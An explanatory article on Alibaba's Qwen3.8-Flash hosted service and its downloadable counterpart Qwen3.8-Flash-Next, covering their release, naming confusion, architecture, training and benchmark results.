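# Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: Alibaba's managed model and its downloadable counterpart

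## What Alibaba released in August 2026

On 26 August 2026, the Chinese technology company Alibaba released an artificial intelligence model in two forms, Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Qwen3.8-Flash is a paid service that Alibaba runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a set of files that anyone can download and run on hardware they choose. Both accept text, images and video and answer in text. Alibaba describes the service as a version of the downloadable model with extra features for commercial use, such as ready-made tools and a higher default limit on how much material the model can handle at once.

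Alibaba's Qwen team, known in Chinese as Qianwen, developed the model. Alibaba is China's biggest spender on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba releases smaller, cost-effective Qwen AI model* (2026), and has pledged more than 380 billion yuan (about US$57 billion) to it over three years. At the start of August, Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in the series, with 2.4 trillion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B within a week, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handled only text, although Alibaba had advertised the model's ability to work with images. Alibaba's hosted and downloadable offerings therefore already differed when Qwen3.8-Flash appeared three weeks later.

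"Flash" is Qwen's label for its cheaper models. Alibaba Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, recommends an earlier Flash model, qwen3.6-flash, to customers who want to spend less than they would on a larger model.

### A service and a set of weights

A model is open-weight if people can download its trained parameters, whatever the licence allows and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. "Open-weight" is a safer term for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next than "open-sourced", which most launch reports used, because Qwen published the weights under its own licence.

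Anyone with the weights can run the model without sending anything to Alibaba. On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, described trying the model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from the chipmaker Nvidia. He had two compressed copies, of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes, draw pelicans. Both came from Unsloth, a company that repackages open-weight models in smaller formats. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

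Qwen3.8-Flash, by contrast, is a managed model, which means Alibaba keeps it on its own machines and sells access to it. Customers use it through Alibaba's own products or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Alibaba sells API access to its models on two platforms, QwenCloud and Model Studio. Alibaba Cloud advertises compatibility with the API formats of OpenAI and Anthropic on its documentation page, *qwen3.8-flash*, so that programmers can connect the model to existing coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Some customers buy access through a reseller, but Alibaba still runs the model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the listing *Qwen3.8 Flash* has only one provider, Alibaba Cloud's international business.

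Qwen3.8-Flash is a managed model because Alibaba operates the machines that run it, and Alibaba can change or withdraw it. Users who download the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next weights operate the machine themselves and must provide the memory and processors. An API alone does not make a model managed, since programs that run downloaded weights can also offer one on the user's own computer. Qwen gives instructions for setting one up with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

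Both forms of the model read and write in tokens, which are units of text, image or video. A token of English text is often a word or a piece of one. Alibaba also bills for the service by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the instructions, any documents, the earlier turns of a conversation and the model's reply. Alibaba Cloud equates one million tokens, the default window of Qwen3.8-Flash, with about 750,000 English words, or eight to ten novels. At the same rate, the 262,144 tokens that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next accepts without adjustment are just under 200,000 words, or a little over two novels.

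### From preview to service, 25 to 27 August

The first notice was DoNews' *阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash-Next模型将于8月26日23时开源* (2026), a Chinese news item timed at 23:02 on 25 August. It said Qwen would publish Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a second version in FP8 at 23:00 Beijing time the next day on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing AI models. FP8 is a format that saves memory by storing each parameter in eight bits instead of the usual sixteen. DoNews labels the item as AI-generated, which would make it weak evidence by itself, but TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) reported the same hour and the same two versions the following afternoon. Qwen said the release was meant to let developers prepare for Qwen4, its next generation of models. Neither outlet mentioned a paid service or used the name Qwen3.8-Flash.

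That name came with the announcement on the evening of 26 August, more than two hours before the scheduled download. At 20:42 the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) relayed a notice from Qwen in *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026). In it, Qwen said it was officially releasing Qwen3.8-Flash and would add it to its office assistant that night, with API access "coming soon" (即将上线). Twenty-one minutes later, the technology desk of the news portal ifeng (凤凰网科技) reported in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) that Alibaba was releasing the model and open-sourcing it at the same time.

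The weights followed the same day. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, announces that Qwen had open-sourced the model "today". SGLang supported the model immediately, after its developers had worked with Qwen and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, so engineers outside Alibaba had evidently been preparing before the public release. Qwen published the weights on Hugging Face, the largest international site for sharing models, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with the FP8 version on a separate page.

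The API's exact opening date is less clear. Yicai, in its version of the notice, described the API as upcoming, while ifeng implied that developers and companies could already get it from Qwen's platform. OpenRouter lists 26 August as the release date, though resellers may copy the date of an announcement. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page for the service was online by 27 August, so outside developers seem to have waited at most about a day after the announcement for the API.

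Alibaba first released Qwen3.8-Flash in QwenWork, its AI assistant for office tasks, on the evening of 26 August, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Qianwen Office launched Qwen3.8-Flash for the first time* (2026), whose title uses QwenWork's Chinese name. The model powers a new Standard mode, open to all users. An Advanced mode remains for harder work, and Qwen estimates that about 5% of daily tasks need it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s QwenWork adds Qwen3.8-Flash with a new Standard mode* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Alibaba also released the international version of QwenWork that day, mainly targeting Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

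QwenWork uses an office-specific version of Qwen3.8-Flash, according to Zhitongcaijing. The model team and the QwenWork team trained it further to plan in several steps, choose tools and compress context. Alibaba says the new Standard mode generates tasks twice as fast and uses 75% fewer tokens on average. Those figures come from the company's own office tests and reflect the extra training and new surrounding software as well as the new model, so they are a poor guide to how Qwen3.8-Flash behaves through the API and an even poorer guide to how the downloaded weights behave.

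### One name for two products

Qwen itself started the confusion over names by using "Qwen3.8-Flash" for both models in a notice that Yicai relayed. Qwen described the model as having a native window of 262,144 tokens, which users could extend to one million. That is the specification of the downloadable weights, but Qwen also promised API access to Qwen3.8-Flash, which is the service. Newsrooms that worked from Alibaba's announcements repeated the mistake. Bloomberg reported that the company had made "the Qwen3.8-Flash" downloadable, and Pandaily ran the headline *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8-Flash*. The SGLang developers and Willison, who had the files, called the downloadable model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

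Because of this confusion, sources give different figures for "Qwen3.8-Flash". The Yicai notice lists its context window as 262,144 tokens and Alibaba Cloud's documentation lists one million, and each number is right for one of the products. ifeng credited "Qwen3.8-Flash" with a 9.1-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, but that is the gap between the scores Qwen published for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (62.5) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53.4). In coverage of the launch, the subject of a passage is a safer guide to which model it describes than the name it uses. Passages about downloading, hardware or fine-tuning concern Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and passages about API prices concern Qwen3.8-Flash.

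"Next" refers to the next generation of Qwen models, whose design the weights preview, though it can also be misread as meaning the successor to Qwen3.8-Flash. Qwen used the word in the same way in September 2025 for Qwen3-Next, which LMSYS says previewed the design of Qwen3.5.

In its model card for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026), published with the weights, Qwen calls Qwen3.8-Flash "the official version based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with more production features". These features include a default context window of one million tokens and official built-in tools, such as web search, that Alibaba supplies and runs. (With function calling, the more common arrangement, the model requests a tool that the developer supplies and runs.) The description leaves open whether the service runs exactly the published parameters or a version that Alibaba has trained further, as it did for QwenWork.

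"Based on" can also be misread because "base model" is a technical term. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of material. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow a user's requests. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, which produces a post-trained model.

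Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a post-trained model, and Qwen's model card lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". It can therefore answer questions and carry out tasks without further training, and by default it writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team's technical report (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also describes a base model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-Base, and compares it with the base models of Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus. Scores for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-Base are from an earlier stage of training than the model users download.

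Hugging Face uses the term "base model" more loosely. Its page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, one of the sets of compressed copies, lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under "Base model" only because Unsloth made its copies from Qwen's files. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is the base of Qwen3.8-Flash in the same everyday sense, since Alibaba built the service on it.

The two products compare as follows.

| | Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
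|---|---|---|
| Access | Alibaba's API and products such as QwenWork | Download from Hugging Face or ModelScope |
| Default context | 1,000,000 tokens | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,000,000 |
| Tools | Built-in tools and function calling | Function calling, with tools that the user supplies |
| Fine-tuning | Only where Alibaba offers it | By the user, on the weights |
| Payment | By the token | Free download; the user pays for hardware |
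| Licence | Alibaba's terms of service | Qwen Community License 1.0 |

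## The model that both products share

Alibaba has published an architecture only for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but the same one presumably runs behind the paid service built on it.

### One token's path through 48 layers

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers, and revises that vector in 48 layers. A separate vision encoder converts images into vectors that the text model can process. *Millie 2* (Krause, 2026), a paper on running the model on a phone, puts the encoder at 0.45 billion parameters.

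Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, then processes each token on its own with a mixture of experts (MoE). In three layers out of four, the mixing step is a Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-size memory. In the fourth, it is attention, which uses information from individual earlier tokens. The model's version, Qwen Sparse Attention, reads only the most relevant blocks of earlier text. This group of four layers repeats twelve times, for a total of 36 GDN layers and 12 attention layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each of the roughly 248,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those with high scores.

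The expert step works the same way in every layer. An expert is a small network that compresses the token's vector to 640 numbers and expands it again. Each layer has 512 routed experts and one shared expert, which runs for every token. For each token, a router scores all 512 routed experts, runs the ten with the highest scores, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Different tokens can use different routed experts, so the model can have many parameters while using only a small share of them for each token.

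Qwen made two further changes to the standard design. At the second layer, the model searches a very large table for extra information about the last two or three tokens. It also carries four versions of each token's vector from layer to layer instead of one.

### Gated DeltaNet

Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The model must also keep a record of every earlier token. A GDN layer replaces that growing record with a fixed-size matrix, S.

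Each token supplies a key *k*, under which the layer files something, a value *v*, which is the content to file, and a query *q*, which retrieves content. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the update in four lines, where *t* numbers the tokens and the raised T means that the matrix or vector is transposed:

S′ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁

eₜ = vₜ − S′ᵀ kₜ

Sₜ = S′ + βₜ kₜ eₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

The first line is the decay. It multiplies everything in memory by α, a number between 0 and 1, so old content fades unless later tokens renew it. The second line looks up what the memory already holds under the new key and subtracts it from the new value to get the error *e*. The third line writes a share of that error, set by β, back under the same key. The last line reads the updated memory with the query to produce the layer's output.

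Suppose the memory holds the value 10 under some key, and a new token arrives with the same key and the value 5. With a decay α of 0.9, the stored value falls to 9. The error is 5 − 9 = −4, and with β at 0.5 the layer adds half of it, leaving 7. With β at 1, it would replace the old value with 5. Simpler forms of linear attention would add the two values, so a key that came up often would accumulate an ever larger and less meaningful total. The layer computes both α and β from the current token, so the model learns when to forget and when to overwrite.

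Each GDN layer has 48 such matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, about 786,000 in all, however long the text is. A memory of that size cannot reproduce every detail of a long text, which is why Qwen kept attention in every fourth layer.

To test the layout, the Qwen team trained three smaller models with different mixing layers. Each had 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token (25B-A3B). The team trained each model on 400 billion tokens with a context of 4,000 tokens, then on 80 billion with a context of 32,000. The model with attention in every layer averaged 49.87% on nine benchmarks. A hybrid in which three-quarters of the layers attended only to the last 128 tokens averaged 51.15%, and the GDN hybrid averaged 53.81%.

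The GDN hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine benchmarks. It scored almost eight points higher on MultiPL-E, which tests programming in several languages, but 1.3 points lower on EvalPlus, another programming test. Opposite results on two tests of similar skills suggest that the individual scores are noisy and that the average deserves more weight. The Qwen team cautions that the experiment does not show which part of the design caused each improvement.

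Researchers outside Alibaba have found a similar advantage. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, took Olmo 3, a model of about 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced three-quarters of its mixing layers with GDN layers. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. It was slightly worse at code and general questions after the main stage of pre-training, but led in every category after a further stage on selected data. Olmo Hybrid has no experts and uses a slightly different GDN update, so these results are stronger evidence for the three-to-one mixture than for Qwen's exact version of it.

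### The n-gram table

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens. A language model normally starts with the same vector for a token wherever it appears, so later layers have to distinguish the "York" in "New York" from the one in "Duke of York". Qwen3.8-Flash-Next adds a table of vectors for pairs and triples of tokens, so it can look up a vector for "New York" directly.

According to LMSYS, eight hash functions (fixed formulas that turn an input into a row number) take the current token and the one before it, and eight more take the current token and the previous two. Each of the 16 row numbers points to 160 stored values, which the model joins into one vector of 2,560 numbers. The model then compares that vector with the information it already holds about the token, and the result determines how much of the vector it adds. There are far more possible pairs and triples than rows,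 so unrelated n-grams sometimes share a row, but two n-grams are unlikely to share a row under all eight functions.

The model card lists 20 million n-gram entries, so the table has 16 lookups × 20 million rows × 160 values, or 51.2 billion parameters. Almost none of these parameters require computation. Qwen chose the second layer because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory while the first layer is still running. In Qwen's tests of other positions, no depth was consistently better.

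The Qwen team measured the table's benefit by training models that differed only in the table's size, given here as a multiple of the 250,000-token vocabulary. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. GSM8K contains school math problems, and C-Eval contains Chinese exam questions.

| Table size | Loss | MMLU | GSM8K | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 62.78 | 59.21 | 66.91 |
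| 20× | 1.553 | 64.14 | 65.09 | 71.75 |
| 50× | 1.541 | 64.71 | 64.00 | 72.12 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 64.70 | 63.08 | 73.75 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 64.85 | 62.96 | 74.94 |

Loss fell each time the table grew, but the smallest table produced most of the benchmark gain. With larger tables, MMLU scores levelled off and GSM8K scores fell slightly, while the Chinese scores kept rising. The released table has 20 million entries, about 80 times the vocabulary size, which is between the middle sizes in the experiment.

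The researchers added these larger tables to the existing model without removing any experts. When they instead removed experts to make room for the table, keeping the total number of parameters the same, benchmark scores did not clearly improve. The table therefore works better as a low-overhead addition to the experts than as a replacement for them.

Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, tested what the finished model uses its table for by making every lookup return zero. The average score across 40 tasks fell from 75.6 to 72.4. The loss was concentrated in factual recall, with PopQA dropping from 36.3 to 26.6 and TriviaQA from 82.3 to 73.4, while MMLU lost less than a point. The same treatment took LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with an n-gram table, from 68.2 to 30.5. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next evidently relies much less on its table, although the table makes up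 more than a quarter of the stored parameters. A model trained without a table might have learned some of those facts in its other parameters, so the test probably overstates what the table contributes.

### The gated residual

In a standard model, each step adds its output to a single running vector, the residual stream, and later steps work from the total. An early layer's output can therefore be obscured by what later layers add. Qwen's gated residual keeps four parallel vectors, called branches, which all start as copies of the token's initial vector. Each mixing step and expert step reads from the four branches and writes back to them.

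To read, the model rescales each branch R to a standard size, which gives R̂. It then computes a gate G between 0 and 1 for every number in every branch, multiplies and takes the average (⊙ means multiplying number by number):

x = ¼ (G₁ ⊙ R̂₁ + G₂ ⊙ R̂₂ + G₃ ⊙ R̂₃ + G₄ ⊙ R̂₄)

The step processes *x* and produces an output *y*. To write, the model adds *y* to each branch *i* in a different strength *s*, a single number between 0 and 2:

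Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + sᵢ y

The read therefore uses 10,240 separate gates, while the write uses only four strengths. The Qwen team chose this design after finding that a finer read improved the model but a finer write made almost no difference. The gates depend on the token, so the same layer can draw on different branches for different words. They account for only about 0.6 billion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*, a page for a compressed copy of the weights.

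In another experiment on 25B-A3B models, each trained on 560 billion tokens, the gated residual averaged 54.66% on the same nine benchmarks, against 50.91% for the ordinary single stream. Four branches with fixed reading and writing weights reached 52.49%. An earlier design called mHC, whose weights also depend on the token, reached 54.47%, so Qwen's version was hardly more accurate. Its main advantages over mHC are that it moves less data through memory and trains more stably.

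Here too, loss was a poor predictor of benchmark performance. Replacing fixed weights with token-dependent ones lowered loss by only 0.002 but raised the benchmark average by almost two points.

The researchers also traced how far each branch carried information in five trained models. In every model, one branch carried it over long distances, typically about 11 layers, while the other three carried it between closer layers. In a 20-layer example, the first GDN layer supplied 13.8% of the input to an attention layer 15 layers later, compared with 2.0% in the same model without the gated residual.

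Some shortcuts looked harmless until post-training. Having each step read only the two branches with the strongest gates barely changed pre-training loss and benchmarks, but clearly lowered quality after post-training. Removing the attention layers' information about word order also hardly changed pre-training results, but it made the post-trained model much more likely to keep writing without ever stopping.

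### 125, 176 or 180 billion parameters

Published parameter counts for the model differ because they include different parts. The main text model has 125 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, adds the n-gram table to reach 176 billion, and Krause, using less rounded numbers, gets 177 billion. The model card lists another 4 billion for multi-token prediction (MTP), an extra layer that drafts several tokens ahead. The main model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens that fit its own predictions. With four drafting steps per round, the model produced about four tokens per round in Qwen's tests, compared with one in ordinary generation.

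The sum is about 180 billion stored parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 360 gigabytes, the size a user gave on the model's Hugging Face discussion page.

According to the published dimensions, each expert has three matrices of 2,560 by 640 numbers, or 4.9 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of the 48 layers, the experts total 120.8 billion parameters. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models to solve visual puzzles, gives the same total. Each token uses only eleven experts per layer, or 2.6 billion parameters across all layers.

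| Part | Stored parameters | Used for one token of text |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 121 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Rest of the main model | about 5 billion | about 4 billion |
| N-gram table | 51 billion | 2,560 values |
| Multi-token prediction | 4 billion | only for drafting |
| Vision encoder | 0.45 billion | none |

Qwen rounds the active parameter count to 6 billion, and Krause puts it at about 6.7 billion. Experts make up nearly all of the main model's storage but less than half of the computation, because every token uses all of each GDN and attention layer.

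### The training recipe

Qwen also changed its optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. Qwen used Muon for most of the large weight matrices. Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. Qwen kept AdamW where Muon didn't help or caused problems. For example, the routers that assign tokens to experts became unstable early in training with Muon.

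The new optimizer and architecture needed different training settings, so the team recalculated the best learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) and batch size (how much text the model processes before each step). Both came out much larger than before. The team tested the new settings on a model with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active, trained on 419 billion tokens. It averaged 60.55% on seven benchmarks, against 56.41% with the settings from Qwen3.5. This four-point gain is about as large as the gain from GDN or from the gated residual, though the models and benchmarks were not identical. Part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's efficiency therefore comes from better-chosen settings.

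Larger steps normally make training less stable. Loss can jump suddenly, and engineers may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model. To provoke such failures, the Qwen team trained a small model at four times its best learning rate. Loss jumped 183 times per 10,000 steps with the Qwen3.5 design and AdamW, but never with Muon and the gated residual together. The full training run also finished without a jump, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*.

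Many developers start with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. Qwen tried two versions of this and dropped it because the models were no better and needed 18.8% more steps.

### One ninth of the training compute

Qwen claims that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-Base, the model before post-training, roughly matches the base model of Qwen3.7-Plus after about one ninth as much training computation. Qwen3.7-Plus has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active.

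A common approximation puts training computation at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six cancels out when comparing the training compute of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and its predecessor. The new model has 6 billion active parameters to its predecessor's 17 billion, or about a third, and Qwen trained it on about a third as many tokens, so its training took roughly a ninth of the compute. The unrounded parameter ratio of 6 to 17 gives about 1/8.5, and Krause's count of 6.7 billion gives about 1/7.6, so "roughly a ninth" slightly overstates the reduction. The token ratio is harder to check because the technical report does not give the number of training tokens for either model.

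The other half of the claim is that the two models are about equally good. Qwen compared them on 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-Base | Qwen3.7-Plus-Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 89.33 | 85.42 | +3.91 |
| SuperGPQA | 51.36 | 48.42 | +2.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.23 | 70.90 | +2.33 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain | 50.99 | 49.24 | +1.75 |
| BBH | 90.87 | 89.41 | +1.46 |
| EvalPlus | 78.76 | 78.06 | +0.70 |
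| GSM8K | 93.29 | 92.95 | +0.34 |
| MMMLU | 84.86 | 84.53 | +0.33 |
| MMLU | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 |
| GPQA | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 |
| INCLUDE | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 |
| MMLU-Redux | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 |
| MATH | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 |
| MultiPL-E | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 |

The new model leads on eight benchmarks and trails on six, by at most 2.6 points. On average it is 0.6 points ahead, and half of the differences are smaller than one point. These results support Qwen's claim of similar quality, but do not show that the new base model is better overall. Its largest lead is on MGSM, which has mathematics problems in several languages, and its largest deficit is in multilingual programming. SWEBench-Pretrain is a weaker test of programming than its name suggests, because Qwen scores how closely the model's code resembles the correct fix and does not check whether the code works.

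The new model also beat Qwen3.8-27B-Base, which uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, on all 14 benchmarks. Qwen ran all of these tests itself. They do not show how much of the saving comes from the architecture, because the optimizer and training settings also changed, and the training data may have changed too.

In one passage the Qwen team calls the figure a ninth of the "training cost", but the calculation covers only one pre-training run. It leaves out post-training, data, salaries and the design experiments, some of which were large. The team trained a small model five times on 4 trillion tokens each to check the batch size, and trained the 156-billion-parameter model five times to check the learning rate. By the same approximation, those ten runs took as much computation as training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on about 5.4 trillion tokens. Later models can also benefit from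 these experiments, since Qwen4 will use the same architecture.

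## Test results and which of the two they describe

Qwen's published scores and the later independent results all describe Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the downloadable model. No one appears to have published scores for the paid service, Qwen3.8-Flash, under its own name. The downloadable model's scores are therefore the best available guide to the service, but their reliability depends on how closely the two are related.

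### Qwen's scores for the downloadable model

Many of the tests on Qwen's model card are for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools. An agent runs inside a harness, a program that gives the model its task, carries out its commands and returns the results.

In SWE-bench Pro, the model has to fix reported problems in real software projects. SemiAnalysis says the fixes are longer and more complex than those in the older SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE 1.1 checks whether an agent's changes complete a programming task from start to finish. Toolathlon Verified tests whether the model picks the right tools and uses them in the right order. CoWorkBench, which Qwen built, consists of long office tasks in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The model operates a phone in AndroidWorld and a desktop computer in OSWorld 2.0.

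Qwen compared the model with two of its own, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus, and with two from other companies. One of those is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which appears at its "Max" setting.

| Test | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek | Claude |
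|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.5 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 58.7 | 42.2 | 16.5 | 54.4 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 81.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 | – | 77.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole projects) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 91.9 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 73.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 70.3 | – |
| CoWorkBench | 73.9 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
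| JobBench (professional tasks) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 36.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam (very hard agent tasks) | 24.3 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 | – |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| AndroidWorld | 84.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | – | 62.0 |
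| OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.8 | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | 52.3 | 48.0 | 21.5 | – | – |
| ClawEval-MM (tools and images), average | 60.4 | 56.9 | 60.1 | – | 54.7 |
| RecreationBench (rebuilding apps) | 49.9 | 47.1 | 30.2 | – | – |
| Vision2Web (building websites) | 64.0 | 62.9 | 42.1 | – | – |
| ERQA (reasoning for robots) | 72.3 | 65.5 | 69.8 | – | 40.8 |
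| LVBench (long videos) | 76.6 | 72.4 | 76.2 | – | 63.0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 88.5 | 85.9 | 86.9 | – | 73.9 |
| MathVision, without running code | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.3 | – | 65.5 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts), without running code | 84.6 | 83.7 | 85.8 | – | 66.0 |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats DeepSeek's model on 9 of the 11 tests with scores for both, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 of 16. It leads Qwen3.8-27B by 22 points on JobBench and by less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, and the two are level on fully completed OSWorld tasks.

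Some of these comparisons are uneven. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks and reran the other models on the corrected version, but used the officially published score for Claude Opus 4.6. The nine-point lead is therefore between scores on two different versions of the test. For DeepSWE, Qwen tried two harnesses and reported the higher score. CoWorkBench and RecreationBench are Qwen's own tests, and a team can easily build a test that suits the model it is training. DeepSeek's model trails by almost 29 points on CoWorkBench, more than on any other test. On MathVision, by contrast, Qwen gave its rivals a small advantage by running them with two prompts and keeping the better result, while using a single fixed prompt for its own model.

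Before post-training, the base models of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus scored within four points of each other on all 14 of Qwen's tests. Afterwards, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next led by 42 points on DeepSWE and 28 on JobBench. The base-model tests measured different skills, but better post-training probably explains much of the difference. Qwen3.8-Flash could therefore share a base model with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and still perform differently.

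### The same numbers under another name

In its launch report, ifeng listed five leads over Claude Opus 4.6, including the SWE-bench Pro lead it credited to "Qwen3.8-Flash". Each lead matches the difference between Qwen's scores for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Lead reported for "Qwen3.8-Flash" | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next minus Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 9.1 | 62.5 − 53.4 = 9.1 |
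| JobBench | nearly 20 | 55.7 − 36.6 = 19.1 |
| AndroidWorld | 22.5 | 84.5 − 62.0 = 22.5 |
| MathVision | 25.1 | 90.6 − 65.5 = 25.1 |
| ERQA | 31.5 | 72.3 − 40.8 = 31.5 |

The scores agree to a tenth of a point on four tests, so they are the same measurements under another name. Separate test runs would almost never match that closely, even with identical weights, because the model's answers vary from run to run. ifeng also described the model as close to Claude Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model that Qwen left out of its table.

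Qwen confused the names in its launch post on X, as it did in its Chinese notice. It introduced Qwen3.8-Flash as "now open-weight" and then promised that "the production version Qwen3.8-Flash" would soon be available through the API. Van Weelie (2026), in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, listed several of the same scores under the correct name and warned that they were Alibaba's own.

The shared scores do not show whether both products use the same checkpoint, or saved set of trained parameters. Qwen may have reused the scores because the parameters are identical, or it may have tested only the downloadable model and treated the results as good enough for both.

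Qwen's wording has become vaguer since its previous generation of small models. Its model card for an earlier download, which Unsloth copied in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, called Qwen3.5-Flash "the hosted version corresponding to" the weights, which suggests identical parameters. In August, Qwen instead used "based on", which allows for further training. The version in QwenWork did get further training, so at least one model sold under the Qwen3.8-Flash name differs from the download.

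Neither of the two extra features that Qwen names for the service requires new parameters. Alibaba can attach web search and other tools to an existing model, and users can extend the download's context window to one million tokens by changing its settings. The API probably runs the published checkpoint or a close variant of it, but Alibaba has not confirmed this.

### Independent tests

The most detailed outside result comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 40 on version 4.3 of the index, according to the company's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized Anthropic model released in June, scored 32. On the same version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 scored 35 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 34, according to the company's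 *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. These results support Qwen's claim that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is better overall than those last two models.

The index combines ten tests, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did best on those that involve working with tools.

| Test | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, Elo rating) | 1587 | 1178 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (real-world work, Elo rating) | 1647 | 1308 |
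| AutomationBench-AA (tasks in business software) | 56% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (work on a command line) | 25% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 16% | 9% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 (long documents) | 80% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 36% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 54% |
| CritPt (physics) | 11% | 15% |
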